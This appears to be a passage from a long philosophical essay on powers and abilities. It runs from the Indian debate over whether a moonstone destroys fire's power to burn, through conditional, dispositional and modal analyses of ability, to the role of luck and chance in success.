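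If the power is temporary, whatever lights the fire might also give it its power. Keith attributes a view of this kind to Prabhākara, who held that the powers of temporary things come into being and disappear with those things. This explains why a newly lit fire can burn, but not why it loses its power while still alight and regains it without being relit. The Mīmāṃsaka has to say that the sunstone produces the new power, so the sunstone must have a power of its own.

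An endless series of this sort may not be a problem. The sunstone could have acquired its power when it formed, from causes that had acquired theirs earlier, just as every hen comes from an egg and every egg from a hen. The series would be a serious problem only if all the powers had to exist at once, and the Mīmāṃsaka doesn't have to claim that they do.

The Mīmāṃsaka replied that people have to accept powers and should therefore conceive of them in a way that avoids the regress. Jayanta answered that people don't have to accept them and that powers are a needless duplication. This is stronger than the regress argument because it relies only on the fact that the gems and the fire already account for when cloth burns.

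Jayanta found a second duplication in the Mīmāṃsā account. Mīmāṃsakas believed that a cause produces its effect through an imperceptible operation, and he asked why they also needed an imperceptible power. They answered that even a cause with the power is never observed to produce its effect until it performs the operation. The distinction is reasonable, since a pianist who can play must still do something to make music. But Jayanta replied that if people know this from observation, the operation can't be imperceptible.

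### The power as the fire's own nature

The eighth-century Buddhist philosopher Śāntarakṣita rejected a separate power on different grounds. His argument, translated in Jha (1937), *The Tattvasangraha*, starts from the fact that people see fire burning things. If a power distinct from the fire does the burning, the fire does nothing, and for Śāntarakṣita, as for Ratnakīrti later, a thing that has no effects does not exist. If the fire does the burning, a separate power has nothing left to do. He concludes that the power is the fire itself, which is by nature able to burn things. His commentator Kamalaśīla adds that "the power of the fire" seems to refer to two things only because of its wording. The English phrase "the city of Rome" similarly seems to refer to both a city and Rome, though they are the same thing.

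The argument works if the power acts in the fire's place, but it works less well if the power is a property of the fire. A knife cuts because it is sharp, but nobody concludes that the sharpness does the cutting while the knife does nothing. Kumārila, who thought of powers as qualities, could say that fire likewise burns by having its power.

If the power to burn is the fire's own nature, as Śāntarakṣita holds, the fire can't lose it and still be the same fire. A Buddhist who believes that things last only a moment can accept this. He can say that the fire beside the moonstone is a new fire that arose without the ability to burn cloth, just as Ratnakīrti said that the seed in the field is not the seed from the granary. Śāntarakṣita does say, in *Tattva Sangraha Vol 1*, that fire's powers depend on the fire's own causes and so are not effective at all times, and the presence of a gem could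 be among those causes. But anyone who thinks that the same fire can last an evening would have to give up that belief to accept this explanation of why the cloth didn't burn.

### What loss and return can establish

At least three explanations fit the story. The moonstone may destroy a power in the fire, as the Mīmāṃsakas thought. The fire may keep its power while the moonstone blocks it. Or there may be no power in addition to the fire, and the moonstone's arrival removes one of the conditions for burning. Under all three explanations, the fire will burn cloth, stop, and burn it again, so repeating the sequence can't show which is correct, or even whether there is a power in the fire.

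The idea of a blocked power should appeal to people who believe in powers, because it lets them say that a fire can have a power without showing it. In this case, the Mīmāṃsakas instead inferred from the fire's failure to burn that it had lost its power, which comes close to the Megarian view that a builder who isn't building can't build. But a defender of powers who says that the moonstone only blocks the power can't use the gem to prove that the power exists. If the fire keeps its power throughout, the gems rather than the power explain why it burns at some times and not at others.

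Holding a pan of water over the fire while the moonstone is beside it could help show whether the gem affects the fire or the cloth. If the water stays cold, the fire has probably changed. If the water boils as usual, the fire is still hot, and the explanation may lie in the cloth. One could check this by leaving a cloth beside the moonstone for a while and then holding it in a different fire. The Mīmāṃsā argument doesn't consider that the cloth might have changed, although burning depends as much on what burns as on the fire.

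It would also help to know how the burning returns. If a fire was moved a mile from the moonstone and still couldn't burn cloth until someone brought a sunstone, the moonstone would seem to have done something lasting to it. According to Viswanatha, taking the moonstone away is enough to restore the burning. That fits a block better than damage, since a hand over an electric torch stops the light only while it is there. But this is only modest evidence, because the fire might lose its power and gain a new one as soon as the moonstone is gone. The most informative test would be to find out which property of a flame sets cloth alight, and then measure whether the moonstone changes it.

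Suppose someone did this and found that the moonstone cools the flame. Step 4 of the Mīmāṃsā argument would then be right that the fire had lost something. A Mīmāṃsaka could say that this was its power, but a Nyāya philosopher could add heat to the list of conditions and still see no need for a power as well. Śāntarakṣita could say that heat was part of the fire's nature all along. The measurement would not settle whether the power to burn is anything more than being hot enough to burn things.

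The Mīmāṃsakas had another argument for powers, which doesn't depend on the gem. They said that without powers, anything might produce anything, since fire and water are equally substances. Shah reports that Jayanta answered that people learn which causes have which effects by observing what occurs together and what is absent together. That explains how we know that fire burns cloth and water doesn't, but not why. The same question arose with the tennis player and the beginner on the train, and the gem story can't help to answer it because it concerns only one fire, with and without the gem.

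## Success if one tried: the conditional account and its counterexamples

The tennis player and the beginner on the train differ in what would happen if each had a racquet and tried to serve. On the conditional account, that difference is all there is to having the ability. Its simplest form has one version for things and another for people:

- A glass is fragile if and only if it would break if someone struck it.
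- A person is able to do A if and only if she would do A if she tried to.

The phrase "if and only if" combines two claims. The first is that everyone who is able to do A would do it if they tried, which is false if even one able person would fail. The second is that everyone who would do A if they tried is able to do it, which is false if even one person who is unable to do A would do it if they tried.

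David Hume gave an early version in 1748, when he defined liberty as "a power of acting or not acting, according to the determinations of the will". He thought everyone who is not a prisoner in chains has this power, and that the long dispute about free will was therefore mostly about words. G. E. Moore revived the idea in 1912. If "I could have stood up" means only that I would have stood up if I had chosen to, it can be true even if earlier events made it certain that I would stay in my chair. Ryle's remark that brittle glass would fly into fragments if struck has the same conditional form. Vetter's *Are Abilities Dispositions?* also counts Ryle as an ancestor of a different view, on which an ability is a disposition to succeed in what one does.

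The account is attractive partly because it explains ability in terms of what a person would do if she tried, without relying on the idea of ability. We can't see an ability that a person isn't using, but we can ask her to serve a tennis ball and watch whether she does. The account also gives roughly the right answers. Most people would succeed if they tried to walk and fail if they tried to fly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that anyone who rejects the account still has to explain why it comes so close to being right.

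### When the test changes the thing

The philosopher C. B. Martin imagined a machine, the electro-fink, that provides a counterexample to each half of the "if and only if". The machine is attached to a wire. On one setting, it makes a dead wire live the moment a conductor touches it. Before the touch, the wire lacks the disposition to pass a current, but the conditional is true because the wire would pass one if a conductor touched it. On the reverse setting, the machine makes a live wire go dead the moment a conductor touches it. Before the touch, that wire has the disposition, but the conditional is false.

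Philosophers call a disposition finkish if the test for it would take it away. According to *On Two Recent Defenses of The Simple Conditional Analysis of Disposition-Ascriptions*, Martin inferred from such cases that dispositions are real properties that conditionals can't explain away. In *Finkish Dispositions*, Lewis (1997) accepted the counterexamples but suspected that Martin had overreacted, since a more careful conditional might do better.

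Lewis first answered an objection about timing. If the machine takes a moment to act, some current flows before the wire goes dead, so the conditional seems to be true. If it takes no time, it is unlike any machine we know of, and our judgements about it may be unreliable. Lewis replied that many dispositions take time to produce their effects. Suppose the effect is a current strong and long enough to kill somebody. An ordinary fast circuit breaker can cut off the current before it kills.

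One could also reply that a thing which protects itself when struck isn't fragile. Lewis answered with the example of a sorcerer who is fond of one glass from a production line. The sorcerer does nothing to the glass, but if anyone strikes it, he will immediately cast a spell that stops it breaking. His glass is an exact copy of the others, which are fragile, so Lewis concludes that his is fragile too. This assumes that exact copies have the same dispositions. Someone who rejects that assumption can keep the simple conditional, but must then accept that exact copies can differ in fragility because a sorcerer intends to protect one of them.

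### Masks and mimics

Mark Johnston introduced the term "mask" in 1992. The friend who grips the tennis player's arm masks her ability to serve, and packing masks the fragility of a glass. Vetter and Jaster (2017), in *Dispositional accounts of abilities*, give the example of someone who can do a handstand but is standing in a shaky boat. She would fall over if she tried, though she hasn't lost what she learned. Masks refute only the claim that anyone who has an ability would succeed if they tried.

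Mimics refute the other claim, that a system has an ability if it would succeed if it tried. A concrete block wired to a touch-triggered bomb would break if someone struck it, but concrete isn't fragile. Similarly, a student whose friend whispers the answers would get them right if she tried, but that doesn't show whether she knows any chemistry.

It is not always obvious what counts as a mimic. Lewis describes a man who hates styrofoam so much that he comes and tears apart any styrofoam dish he hears being struck. Dishes near him are disposed to end up broken if struck, but not by the direct process that usually breaks fragile things, and Lewis isn't sure whether calling them fragile would be false or only misleading. For other dispositions, an indirect process can be enough. HIV kills mainly by weakening the body's defences so that other infections can do the damage, and everyone still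 calls it lethal. So whether an indirect success counts depends on what the disposition word means, and we can't work that out from the conditional alone.

### The missed putt and the red candy

Suppose a good golfer misses an easy putt. She tried and the ball didn't go in, so it is false that she would have holed it if she tried. But she presumably had the ability to hole it. In Vetter's version, a gust of wind carries the ball away, and the wind is a mask. The case is harder for the conditional account if there was no wind, because good golfers miss some short putts for no particular reason, without any obstacle that would explain the miss.

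A defender can say that the conditional describes only specific ability, which the golfer lacked on that occasion, though she kept her general ability. Vetter and Jaster consider someone who tries to pick up a coin and lets it slip. On this defense, he lacked the specific ability to pick it up, and so does everyone who tries something and fails, which is the Megarian view again, restricted to attempts. It seems more natural to say that people sometimes fail at what they are able to do, which is why Jaster's own account is based on how often someone succeeds across many possible situations.

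In Keith Lehrer's 1968 example, a man is offered a bowl of small round red candies. He has a pathological aversion to them, perhaps because they remind him of drops of blood, and he cannot bring himself to touch one. If he had chosen to take one, he would have succeeded, since there is nothing wrong with his hand. The conditional is therefore true even though he can't take a candy.

One response is to distinguish physical from psychological ability and defend the conditional as an account of the physical kind. The distinction is useful, because a doctor examining the man's hand would want to know whether it works. But the account was meant to explain the ordinary notion of ability, which, as the Stanford Encyclopedia notes, seems to include psychological requirements as well as physical ones.

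Vetter compares the candy to Martin's dead wire, since in both cases the ability is missing now but would be present at the time of the test. The comparison is inexact because touching the wire makes it live, whereas the man would try to take the candy only if his phobia had already gone. When we imagine him trying, we are therefore imagining him without the phobia.

### Lewis's repair

Lewis's remedy for finks is to suppose that the basis stays in place during the test. At time *t*, *x* is disposed to respond to a stimulus *s* with a response *r* if and only if:

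1. *x* has some intrinsic property B at *t*, and
2. there is a later time *t′* such that, if *x* underwent *s* at *t* and kept B until *t′*, then *s* and *x*'s having B would together be an *x*-complete cause of *r*.

For the sorcerer's glass, B is the structure that makes glass break. The sorcerer would remove it, but under the formula we imagine that it stays until the glass has broken, so the glass counts as fragile. The dead wire has no suitable B before the machine acts, so it doesn't count as live.

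The other details exclude particular mistakes. B has to be intrinsic because of the case of Willie, a weak pacifist whose very large brother would hurt anyone who bothered him. The dangerous disposition belongs to the brother. B also has to help cause the response, or the colour of the glass would qualify. And B has to be everything that *x* itself contributes, which is what "*x*-complete" means. Otherwise a glass that had half of what it needs to break would count as fragile if the blow would supply the other half.

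We can't suppose that the whole glass stays as it is, though that would be simpler. As Lewis points out, a glass that didn't bend, vibrate or compress at all when struck wouldn't break.

The repair doesn't help with masks. A packed glass keeps its structure but doesn't break if someone strikes it. *Lewis' conditional analysis of dispositions revisited and revised* makes this criticism and offers a reformulation meant to deal with masks as well. Lewis himself preferred to describe the stimulus more carefully, so that a poison is something that kills people who swallow it without the antidote. He suspected that the choice between this and talk of masks was only a matter of book-keeping. For mimics, he would describe the response more carefully, so that it includes the process by which fragile things break.

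If being precise about the stimulus and the response is legitimate, it may also save the simple conditional account that Lewis was trying to replace. Choi argues that its defenders can deal with finks in the same way, and that Lewis then had no reason to complicate it. Busck Gundersen (2017) considers several ways of defending Lewis against masks and mimics, and concludes that some fail and the rest threaten to make his changes redundant.

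If we imagine that B stays, we can also attribute dispositions and abilities to things that lack them. Clarke, in *Free Will and Abilities to Act*, borrows the example of a soft-boiled egg from Stephen Yablo. If someone dropped the egg and it kept its mass and shape, it would bounce, so on Lewis's formula it is disposed to bounce. Clarke's human example is Sam, who has a loose nerve in his shoulder. The nerve is still connected, but if Sam tried to raise his arm, the nerve would disconnect and the arm wouldn't move. If we imagine the nerve staying connected, he raises his arm. Yet it seems wrong to say that Sam is able to raise it, and here the simple conditional gives the better answer.

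### Abilities as dispositions to do what one tries to do

Michael Smith, Kadri Vihvelin and Michael Fara, known as the new dispositionalists, drew a different lesson from finks and masks. If the simple conditional fails even for the fragility of glass, its failure for people may show nothing special about abilities. They proposed that abilities are themselves dispositions. On Fara's account, someone is able to do A in circumstances C if and only if she is disposed to do A when she tries to in C. Vihvelin adapts Lewis's analysis of dispositions, with trying as the stimulus. Her 2013 version requires success in only a suitable proportion of test cases, which are situations without masks or mimics.

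This handles the boat and golfer cases well. If a glass wrapped in packing is still disposed to break, a gymnast in a boat can still be disposed to do a handstand when she tries. The golfer can fail on one attempt and still have the disposition, because no disposition has to work every time.

The candy case is more difficult, because the man seems disposed to take a candy when he tries. Fara denies this, because he holds that nothing is disposed to behave in a certain way in circumstances it cannot get into. For example, he says that a rubber ball nailed to a wall isn't disposed to bounce when dropped, since nobody can drop it. Vetter and Jaster report Clarke's reply that nailing a ball to a wall would then make it lose its bounciness. By the same reasoning, salt would stop being soluble once someone sealed it in an unbreakable jar. I think most people would say that the salt is as soluble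 as ever, which counts heavily against Fara's principle even though it gives the right answer about the candy.

Vihvelin says that whether someone who can't try to do something is still able to do it depends on what we are asking. Vetter and Jaster apply her view to Betty, whose coma leaves the machinery for moving her arm intact but prevents her from trying to use it. We can say that Betty is able to raise her arm but unable to try. We can also say that she isn't able to raise it, if we have in mind a larger bundle of dispositions that includes dispositions to form intentions and to reason about what to do. Vetter and Jaster reply that the coma might leave the machinery for those intact too, and prevent only the desires and beliefs that would set it going. They conclude that, in at least one important sense, having an ability requires both working machinery and being able to start the action.

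Clarke supports a similar conclusion with the example of a clever and agile medieval knight who can't look around for an iPhone. The knight has no idea what an iPhone is, so he can't want or intend to look for one. Having no iPhone nearby might stop him finding one, but it wouldn't stop him looking.

Vetter also argues that trying is the wrong trigger for many abilities. People scratch their noses without trying to, and a cyclist on a wet road makes dozens of small corrections that she never chose. Both are using abilities, though they could have tried to do the same things. Some abilities can't be used by trying, such as the ability to play with one's jewellery absent-mindedly, because anyone who tries to do that will be paying attention to it.

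### Trying something else

Mandelkern, Schultheis and Boylan (2017) proposed the act conditional analysis, on which someone can do A if and only if some action is practically available to her such that, if she tried to do it, she would do A. The action she tries need not be A itself. An insomniac who tries to fall asleep may lie awake for hours, but if she tried to read a dull book, she would soon fall asleep. She is therefore able to fall asleep on this analysis, but not on the simple conditional one.

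The requirement that the action be available is meant to handle the candy case. An action is typically available to a person if they could reasonably decide to do it, given the goal in question. If the man's phobia is so severe that he couldn't decide to take a candy, then taking one isn't available to him and he can't do it. The Stanford Encyclopedia objects that the analysis doesn't explain what makes an action available to one person and not to another, and availability sounds very much like a kind of ability.

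Kittle replies more directly that people can have phobias without knowing it. Suppose the man considers taking a candy, sees no reason not to, and decides to take one, and only then finds that he can't reach out his hand. Taking the candy was available to him under the definition, so the analysis wrongly implies that he could take it. Kittle also argues that this problem can't be fixed. On the usual view, trying to do something is already acting, so an account of when someone is able to try would be an account of when someone is able to act. If we had such an account, we wouldn't need the conditional.

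He also doubts that the analysis covers things without minds. An asteroid can cause a mass extinction, but it doesn't try to, and it has no actions available to it. Mandelkern and his colleagues say that when a lift can carry three thousand pounds, the one who tries may be its operator, but an asteroid has no operator. The same difficulty arises for language models, for which philosophers have proposed a separate conditional account.

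The table compares the accounts. Not all of these philosophers discussed every case, so some entries simply follow from the formulas.

| Case | Ordinary verdict | Simple conditional | Vihvelin, adapting Lewis | Fara | Act conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handstand in a shaky boat | Has the general ability | Cannot | Can, because test cases exclude the boat | Can | Cannot, in the specific sense |
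| Missed easy putt | Has the general ability | Cannot | Can, if she succeeds in enough test cases | Can | Cannot, in the specific sense |
| Red candy | Cannot | Can | Depends on what we are asking | Cannot, because he cannot try | Cannot, unless he doesn't know of his phobia |
| Sam's loose nerve | Cannot | Cannot | Can | Unclear | Cannot |

For general ability, Mandelkern and his colleagues ask whether the conditional holds in enough normal situations. This gives the right answers about the boat and the putt, but it has the problem with normal conditions that Kittle raised using his card memorisers.

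### Whether someone with a masked ability is able to act

The new dispositionalists say that a person keeps her ability when something masks it. Clarke objected in 2009 that there is an ordinary sense in which such a person is unable to act. Suppose something would prevent me from doing A if I tried, and I have no say over whether it is there or would stop me. I may still have the capacity, but "it is not up to me whether I exercise that capacity".

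In *Dispositional Abilities*, Whittle (2010) illustrates the objection with Ben, an excellent swimmer who is tied to a chair and watches a child drown in a lake. On Fara's account, the ropes would seem only to mask Ben's ability to swim. But if someone asked Ben why he didn't save the child, "I couldn't" would be a true and complete answer.

The new dispositionalists can reply that their account is about general ability, which Ben has, and that "I couldn't" denies only the specific ability. The reply is consistent, but it makes the account less useful for explaining free will, which is what Hume and Moore wanted it for. Whether we can blame Ben doesn't depend on how well he swims on other days. Whittle argues that the ability relevant to blame is the more specific one, to swim while tied to a chair.

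Whittle uses the same distinction to explain why philosophers have disagreed about masks. Some say that wood in a vacuum chamber is still disposed to burn when heated, and that the vacuum masks this disposition. Others say that the conditions for burning were never right, so there was no failure to explain. Whittle thinks both are partly right, because the wood has the general disposition, which a vacuum can mask, but lacks the disposition to burn in a vacuum. A disposition that specifies every relevant circumstance can't be masked, since any circumstance that might interfere is already part of the specification.

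In the notation *x can do A, given C*, Ben can swim given open water and free limbs, but he cannot swim given that he is tied up with ropes. The ropes are a mask relative to the first claim, because its C excludes them. In the second claim, they are part of the circumstances in which he lacks the ability.

### What "absent any mask" leaves unsaid

Masks show that failure under present conditions doesn't prove that an ability is absent. The gymnast in the boat and the golfer in the wind still have their abilities, though they fail or would fail if they tried, and the glass in its packing is still fragile, though it wouldn't break if struck. One could try to repair the conditional by adding a clause: someone is able to do A if and only if she would do A if she tried and there were no mask.

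The clause is hard to spell out. Vihvelin says that a test case for riding a bicycle needs a bicycle, somewhere to ride and no bullies lurking in the background. Clarke replies that possible masks are endless and need have nothing in common except that they block the ability. If so, we can't say in general what a mask is without already using the idea of the ability, and the definition is circular.

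Listing the masks one by one doesn't fix the conditional account either. Whittle points out that cyanide taken with its antidote is normally harmless but may kill a person whose rare allergy stops the antidote from working. Choi proposed in 2008 to require only that the ordinary conditions for each disposition hold. Whittle's counterexample is a wine glass with one unusually strong spot, which is still fragile even though it survives an ordinary blow to that spot under ordinary conditions.

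The phrase "absent any mask" risks coming to mean "whenever it would succeed". Suppose a man says he can bend spoons by thinking about them, but that sceptics in the room mask the ability. When he fails in front of an audience, he concludes that a sceptic was present. When he fails alone, he decides he must have doubted himself. No test can refute his claim, because it now means only that he bends spoons when he bends them.

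Clarke's point applies to fragility as much as to spoon-bending, but we can describe the packing around a glass without mentioning fragility. We know that the packing protects other glasses of the same kind, which break without it, and we can also remove it and strike the glass. The spoon-bender, by contrast, can identify sceptics only by whether the spoon bends, and he can't point to anyone who bends spoons when the sceptics leave. So we don't need a general definition of a mask in a particular case, provided that whoever blames a failure on a mask can say what it is before the next attempt.

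## Possibility, luck and reliable success

Conditional accounts explain ability by what would happen if someone tried. Some other accounts leave out trying and treat "she can serve" as a claim about what is possible for her. In David Lewis's well-known 1976 version, to say that something can happen is to say that it is compatible with certain facts, and the context usually determines which facts.

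Lewis's example was speaking Finnish. An ape can't speak Finnish, because its larynx and nervous system rule that out. Lewis's own larynx and nervous system didn't, so he could speak Finnish relative to the facts about his body. But he had never learned the language, so he couldn't speak it relative to a larger set of facts that included his lack of training. Ryle's Richard Roe, who can swim if he is willing to learn, is in much the same position.

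If F stands for the facts that a speaker holds fixed, the account is:

*S can do A if and only if S does A in at least one possible situation in which F holds.*

Philosophers call this the modal analysis of ability, and they usually speak of "possible worlds", meaning complete ways that things could have been. F plays much the same part as C in the notation *x can do A, given C*. But the notation requires A to follow often enough once C and the trigger are in place, while the modal analysis requires only that A happen in at least one situation that F allows. Most objections to the modal analysis arise because a single such situation is enough.

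Lewis used the account to describe Tim, a time traveller who goes back to 1921 to shoot his grandfather. Tim has a good rifle, long practice and an easy target, and relative to those facts he can kill his grandfather. But his grandfather lived until 1957, and relative to that fact Tim can't. Lewis thought both statements were true, and that they seem to conflict only because "can" is relative to different facts in each. The Megarian view is the extreme case, in which F contains every fact.

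### Which facts to hold fixed

From 1977, the linguist Angelika Kratzer extended the idea to a family of words that includes "can" and "must". On her account, "can" means that something happens in some of the situations under consideration, and "must" means that it happens in all of them. *Ability and possibility* (Schwarz 2020) gives her example "Hydrangeas can grow here", which is true if hydrangeas grow in some situation with the local soil and climate. Kratzer also ranked situations by how well they meet the goals or norms that matter in the conversation. A parent who says "I can't come to the party, I have to look after my children" could physically get there, but he stays at home in all the best-ranked situations.

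The flexibility is useful because people mean many things by "can". Schwarz considers the sentence "Charley can play the piano". It may mean that Charley has the lasting skills of a pianist, even if his arm is currently broken. Someone who wants music tonight will take the broken arm into account and say he can't play. If Charley has never had a lesson, a teacher may still say he can play, meaning that he could learn. Giving "can" a separate meaning for each use would produce a very long list, whereas the modal analysis needs only one meaning and an F that varies with the use.

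But it seems odd that what Charley is able to do should depend on what other people are interested in. Garrett (2026) reports a similar objection by the philosopher James Van Cleve in *Concluding Notes on “The Paradoxes of Time Travel”*. Van Cleve imagined a man menaced by a crocodile. He objected that on Lewis's account, the man can escape relative to some facts and can't relative to others, and there is no further answer to whether he can escape.

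A defender can reply that once the speaker's interests determine the question, the facts determine the answer. Anyone asking about the crocodile presumably wants to know whether the man would get away if he ran. The length of his legs and the distance to the nearest tree therefore belong in F, and the fact that the crocodile will eventually eat him does not. "Jane can ride a bicycle, given a bicycle" is also true whoever says it. This answers the worry about interests, but the defender has to accept that Jane has many abilities to ride, one for each F, and that none of them is *the* ability.

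A related worry is that other possible worlds seem irrelevant to what makes the claim true. Charley can play because of his finger dexterity, coordination and muscle memory. Schwarz agrees, and says that the analysis is not meant to identify what an ability consists in. He treats the other situations as a convenient way to describe what Charley is like in this one. If so, a realist and a reductionist could both accept the modal analysis as an account of the word "can" and still disagree about abilities.

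Garrett objects that if "compatible" means logically compatible, Lewis's own example fails, because there is no contradiction in a man speaking Finnish without having learned it, or even in an ape speaking it. Garrett adds that speaking Finnish is compatible with Donald Trump being President, but that it would be absurd to say someone can speak Finnish relative to that fact.

The obvious repair is to hold fixed the laws of nature and enough facts about the speaker. That probably excludes the ape, but it may not exclude the man. Someone who knows no Finnish could, by an extraordinary accident, make noises that form a correct Finnish sentence. If one such possibility is enough for ability, his lack of training doesn't make him unable to say the sentence.

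### Kenny's darts player and card player

Anthony Kenny argued in 1975 that ability is not a kind of possibility at all. Logicians write ◇A for "it is possible that A". If ability were a kind of possibility, one would expect it to obey two principles that hold in standard logics of possibility:

- **A → ◇A.** If someone does A, she is able to do A.
- **◇(A or B) → (◇A or ◇B).** If someone is able to do A or B, then she is able to do A or she is able to do B.

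Kenny argued against the principle that doing something implies being able to do it. He described a hopeless darts player who hits the bull once in his life but couldn't do it again, and he denied that the player had the ability to hit the bull.

The principle about "or" fails, according to Kenny, for someone with a pack of cards. If the pack is face down and someone asks him for a card that is either red or black, he can pick one, since any card will do. But he can't pick a red card on request, and he can't pick a black one on request either. The modal analysis implies otherwise:

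1. The player can pick a red or black card.
2. So, by the modal analysis, there is a situation compatible with F in which he picks a red or black card.
3. In that situation, the card he picks is red or it is black.
4. If it is red, then by the modal analysis he can pick a red card. If it is black, he can pick a black card.
5. So he can pick a red card or he can pick a black card.

Step 1 is true and step 5 seems false. The only substantial assumption in between is the modal analysis, so Kenny rejected it.

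Logicians can avoid the darts problem by adopting a weaker logic, K, in which doing A does not imply ◇A. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a natural response, but it doesn't help with the cards because the principle about "or" is provable even in K. Adopting K also fits badly with Lewis's explanation of "can". If F consists of facts, then F holds in the actual situation, so whenever someone does A, there is a situation in which F holds and he does A, which is what Lewis's explanation requires.

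Not everyone is as sure as Kenny about the darts player. In *Ability Modals as Causal Modals*, Santorio discusses Susie, a child who is bad at darts and is about to throw. It sounds wrong for Susie to say "I'm able to hit the bull on this throw", but it also sounds wrong for her mother to say that Susie is unable to, since she might get lucky. "Susie is unable to hit the dartboard, but she will" sounds like a contradiction. If being unable to do something implies not doing it, then doing it implies not being unable to, which is close to the principle that Kenny rejected.

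Timing also seems to matter. In an example from the abstract of *Abilities and Success*, a surfer who says "I can surf that wave" before trying makes a strong claim that surfing it is within her control. Once she has surfed it, it is much harder to deny that she was able to.

Santorio suggests that "able" presupposes a certain kind of cause, namely a state of the person that is sufficient for success in suitable circumstances. For an expert at darts, the causal story has two steps:

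- movement = intention
- hit = min(circumstances, movement)

Each item is 1 if it is present or favourable and 0 if not, and "min" takes the smaller value. In favourable circumstances, the expert's intention to throw is therefore enough for a hit. The movement of a beginner like Susie also depends on chance, so her intention isn't enough. She is neither able nor unable to hit the bull, because both words presuppose that if she hits it, something about her was sufficient for the hit. Similarly, we don't normally say that someone with a lottery ticket is able or unable to win.

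### Reliability, control and potential

In 1988, Mark Brown proposed that someone is able to do A if there is a set of possible situations open to her such that she does A in every situation in the set. One can think of the set as a course of action, such as drawing a card, and of its members as the different ways that action could turn out. The card is red or black in every situation in the set, but it is red in only some of them and black in the others. On this account, the player is able to draw a card that is red or black, but she is not able to draw a red card, nor is she able to draw a black one.

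The derivation is no longer valid, because "every card is red or black" doesn't imply that every card is red or that every card is black. The hopeless darts player is no longer a problem either, because although he hit the bull, he would have missed in most of the other ways the same throw could have gone.

Brown wanted to capture the idea that a person who can hit the bull does more than try and perhaps succeed. He describes the person's success as "(at least) reliable and (perhaps) reproducible" (quoted in Mandelkern's 2024 seminar notes, *Week 2*). But requiring success in *every* situation is too strict if the situations include sudden gusts of wind, because then even a world champion is unable to hit the bull. If they exclude every situation in which the dart misses, a beginner is able to hit it. Brown's account doesn't settle which situations to include, and requiring success in only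 "enough" of them leaves open how many are enough.

*Agents' Abilities* (Jaster, 2020) holds that having an ability is a matter of succeeding in a sufficient proportion of possible situations. For actions, someone is able to do A if she does A in a sufficiently high proportion of the relevant situations in which she intends to. *Adaptive abilities* (Mayr and Vetter, 2023) describes this as replacing the conditional "if she tried, she would" with a proportion. On this account, the good golfer who misses a short putt is still able to hole one, because she holes most of them. Hitting the bull once doesn't give the hopeless darts player the ability to hit it.

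With the cards, a player who intends to draw a red card succeeds in about half the situations, while one who intends to draw a card of either colour succeeds in all of them. If the required proportion is 90 per cent, Jaster's account agrees with Kenny that the player cannot draw a red card on request. If it is 40 per cent, the account implies that he can, and that he can also draw a black one on request. No single threshold seems right for every ability. A professional baseball player who gets a hit in 30 per cent of his at-bats is a very good hitter, but nobody would say that a pilot who lands safely 30 per cent of the time can land a plane.

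The relevant situations are at least as hard to choose as the threshold. Suppose a language model solves a problem 90 per cent of the time when the prompt is clear and 10 per cent of the time when it is vague. The same model succeeds 50 per cent of the time if half the relevant prompts are clear, and 82 per cent of the time if nine out of ten are.

Because there are infinitely many possible situations, Jaster also has to explain what a proportion of them is. Whole numbers show why this is difficult. In the list 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on, every other number is even. But if we list the same numbers as 1, 3, 2, 5, 7, 4 and so on, with two odd numbers before each even one, only a third are even. To talk about proportions of situations, we need to decide how much weight each kind of situation gets, and limiting them to "relevant" ones doesn't settle that.

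Schwarz denies that ability requires reliability. At his best, Usain Bolt could run 100 metres in under ten seconds, though he couldn't have done it just after waking up, after a large meal or on an aeroplane. Success in a few rather special situations was enough for him to have the ability. A defender of Jaster can reply that only races count as relevant situations, but then whether someone has an ability depends mostly on which situations are chosen.

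Schwarz keeps the "at least one situation" condition and explains Kenny's cases by distinguishing two senses of "can". In his example, Maisy wants to open a safe but doesn't know the ten-digit combination. She can dial any ten digits, including the right ones, so there is something she can do that would open the safe. Schwarz calls this an effective ability. She lacks what he calls a transparent ability, because she doesn't know which digits to dial. She would have a transparent ability only if there were a possible situation in which she opens the safe as a result of a decision that justifies her in believing that she will open it, provided it is in her power at all.

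The proviso is there because of an example in which Dotty wrongly believes that the only door of her room is locked. She doesn't expect the door to open, but she knows what to do if it isn't locked, and Schwarz thinks she clearly can open it. If the room had three doors, and trying a locked one would lock the others, she could get out only by luck.

Kenny's beginner can hit the bull and the card player can draw a red card in the effective sense, but not in the transparent sense, because no decision they make would justify expecting that result. The card player can still draw a red or black card in the transparent sense, since he has every reason to expect one or the other. So the principle that someone who can do A or B can do A or can do B fails for transparent ability, even though "can" still means that something happens in at least one situation.

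Schwarz's kind of control depends on knowledge, which has an odd result. He thinks that if a time traveller tells a novice darts player that her next throw will hit the bullseye, she is able to hit it even in the transparent sense. Her aim is no better, so many people would say she has only learned something about the future. It is also unclear how to apply the distinction to things that don't know anything. On this view, a lift has only effective abilities. Whether a language model can have transparent ones depends on whether it knows anything, which philosophers dispute.

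Barbara Vetter explains ability in terms of potentialities, which are properties that people and objects have in themselves. A potentiality has only a manifestation, as in "can break", while a disposition also has a trigger. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Vetter treats potentialities as more fundamental than facts about other possible worlds. This lets the realist say that a potentiality makes it true that Charley can play. But Vetter holds that potentialities obey the principles Kenny attacked, so a potential to draw a red or black card implies a potential to draw a red one or a potential to draw a black one. She therefore needs another explanation of why the card player can't draw a red card on request. We also can't infer how often someone must succeed from the fact that they have a potentiality.

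### How a small chance adds up

Machines without knowledge or intentions make the problem of luck more pressing. In *Ability, control, and chance* (2021), Schwarz imagines a program that takes in a text and outputs a random string of symbols, and asks whether it can translate *War and Peace* from Russian into English. On his account it can, because it outputs a translation in at least one possible situation, but he isn't sure this is right.

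One response is to ignore situations that contain quasi-miracles, Lewis's term for remarkable events with a very low probability. On this view, the program can't translate *War and Peace* but can output any particular string of gibberish of the same length, even though the two outputs are equally likely. Schwarz finds this unsatisfactory too. He also mentions that quantum mechanics gives each of us a tiny chance of jumping 30 metres into the air, and a tiny chance of not leaving the ground when we try to jump. We don't conclude from the second that we can't jump ten centimetres, so probabilities seem to matter to what we count as an ability.

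Suppose a machine outputs random tokens, the fragments of text that language models read and write. If its vocabulary has 50,000 tokens and each is equally likely at every step, the chance that it produces a given five-token answer is (1/50,000)⁵, or about 3 in 10²⁴. Like Kenny's card player, the machine is certain to produce some result but cannot produce a particular one on request.

More attempts make a success more likely. If the chance of success on each attempt is *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is:

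*1 − (1 − p)ᵏ*

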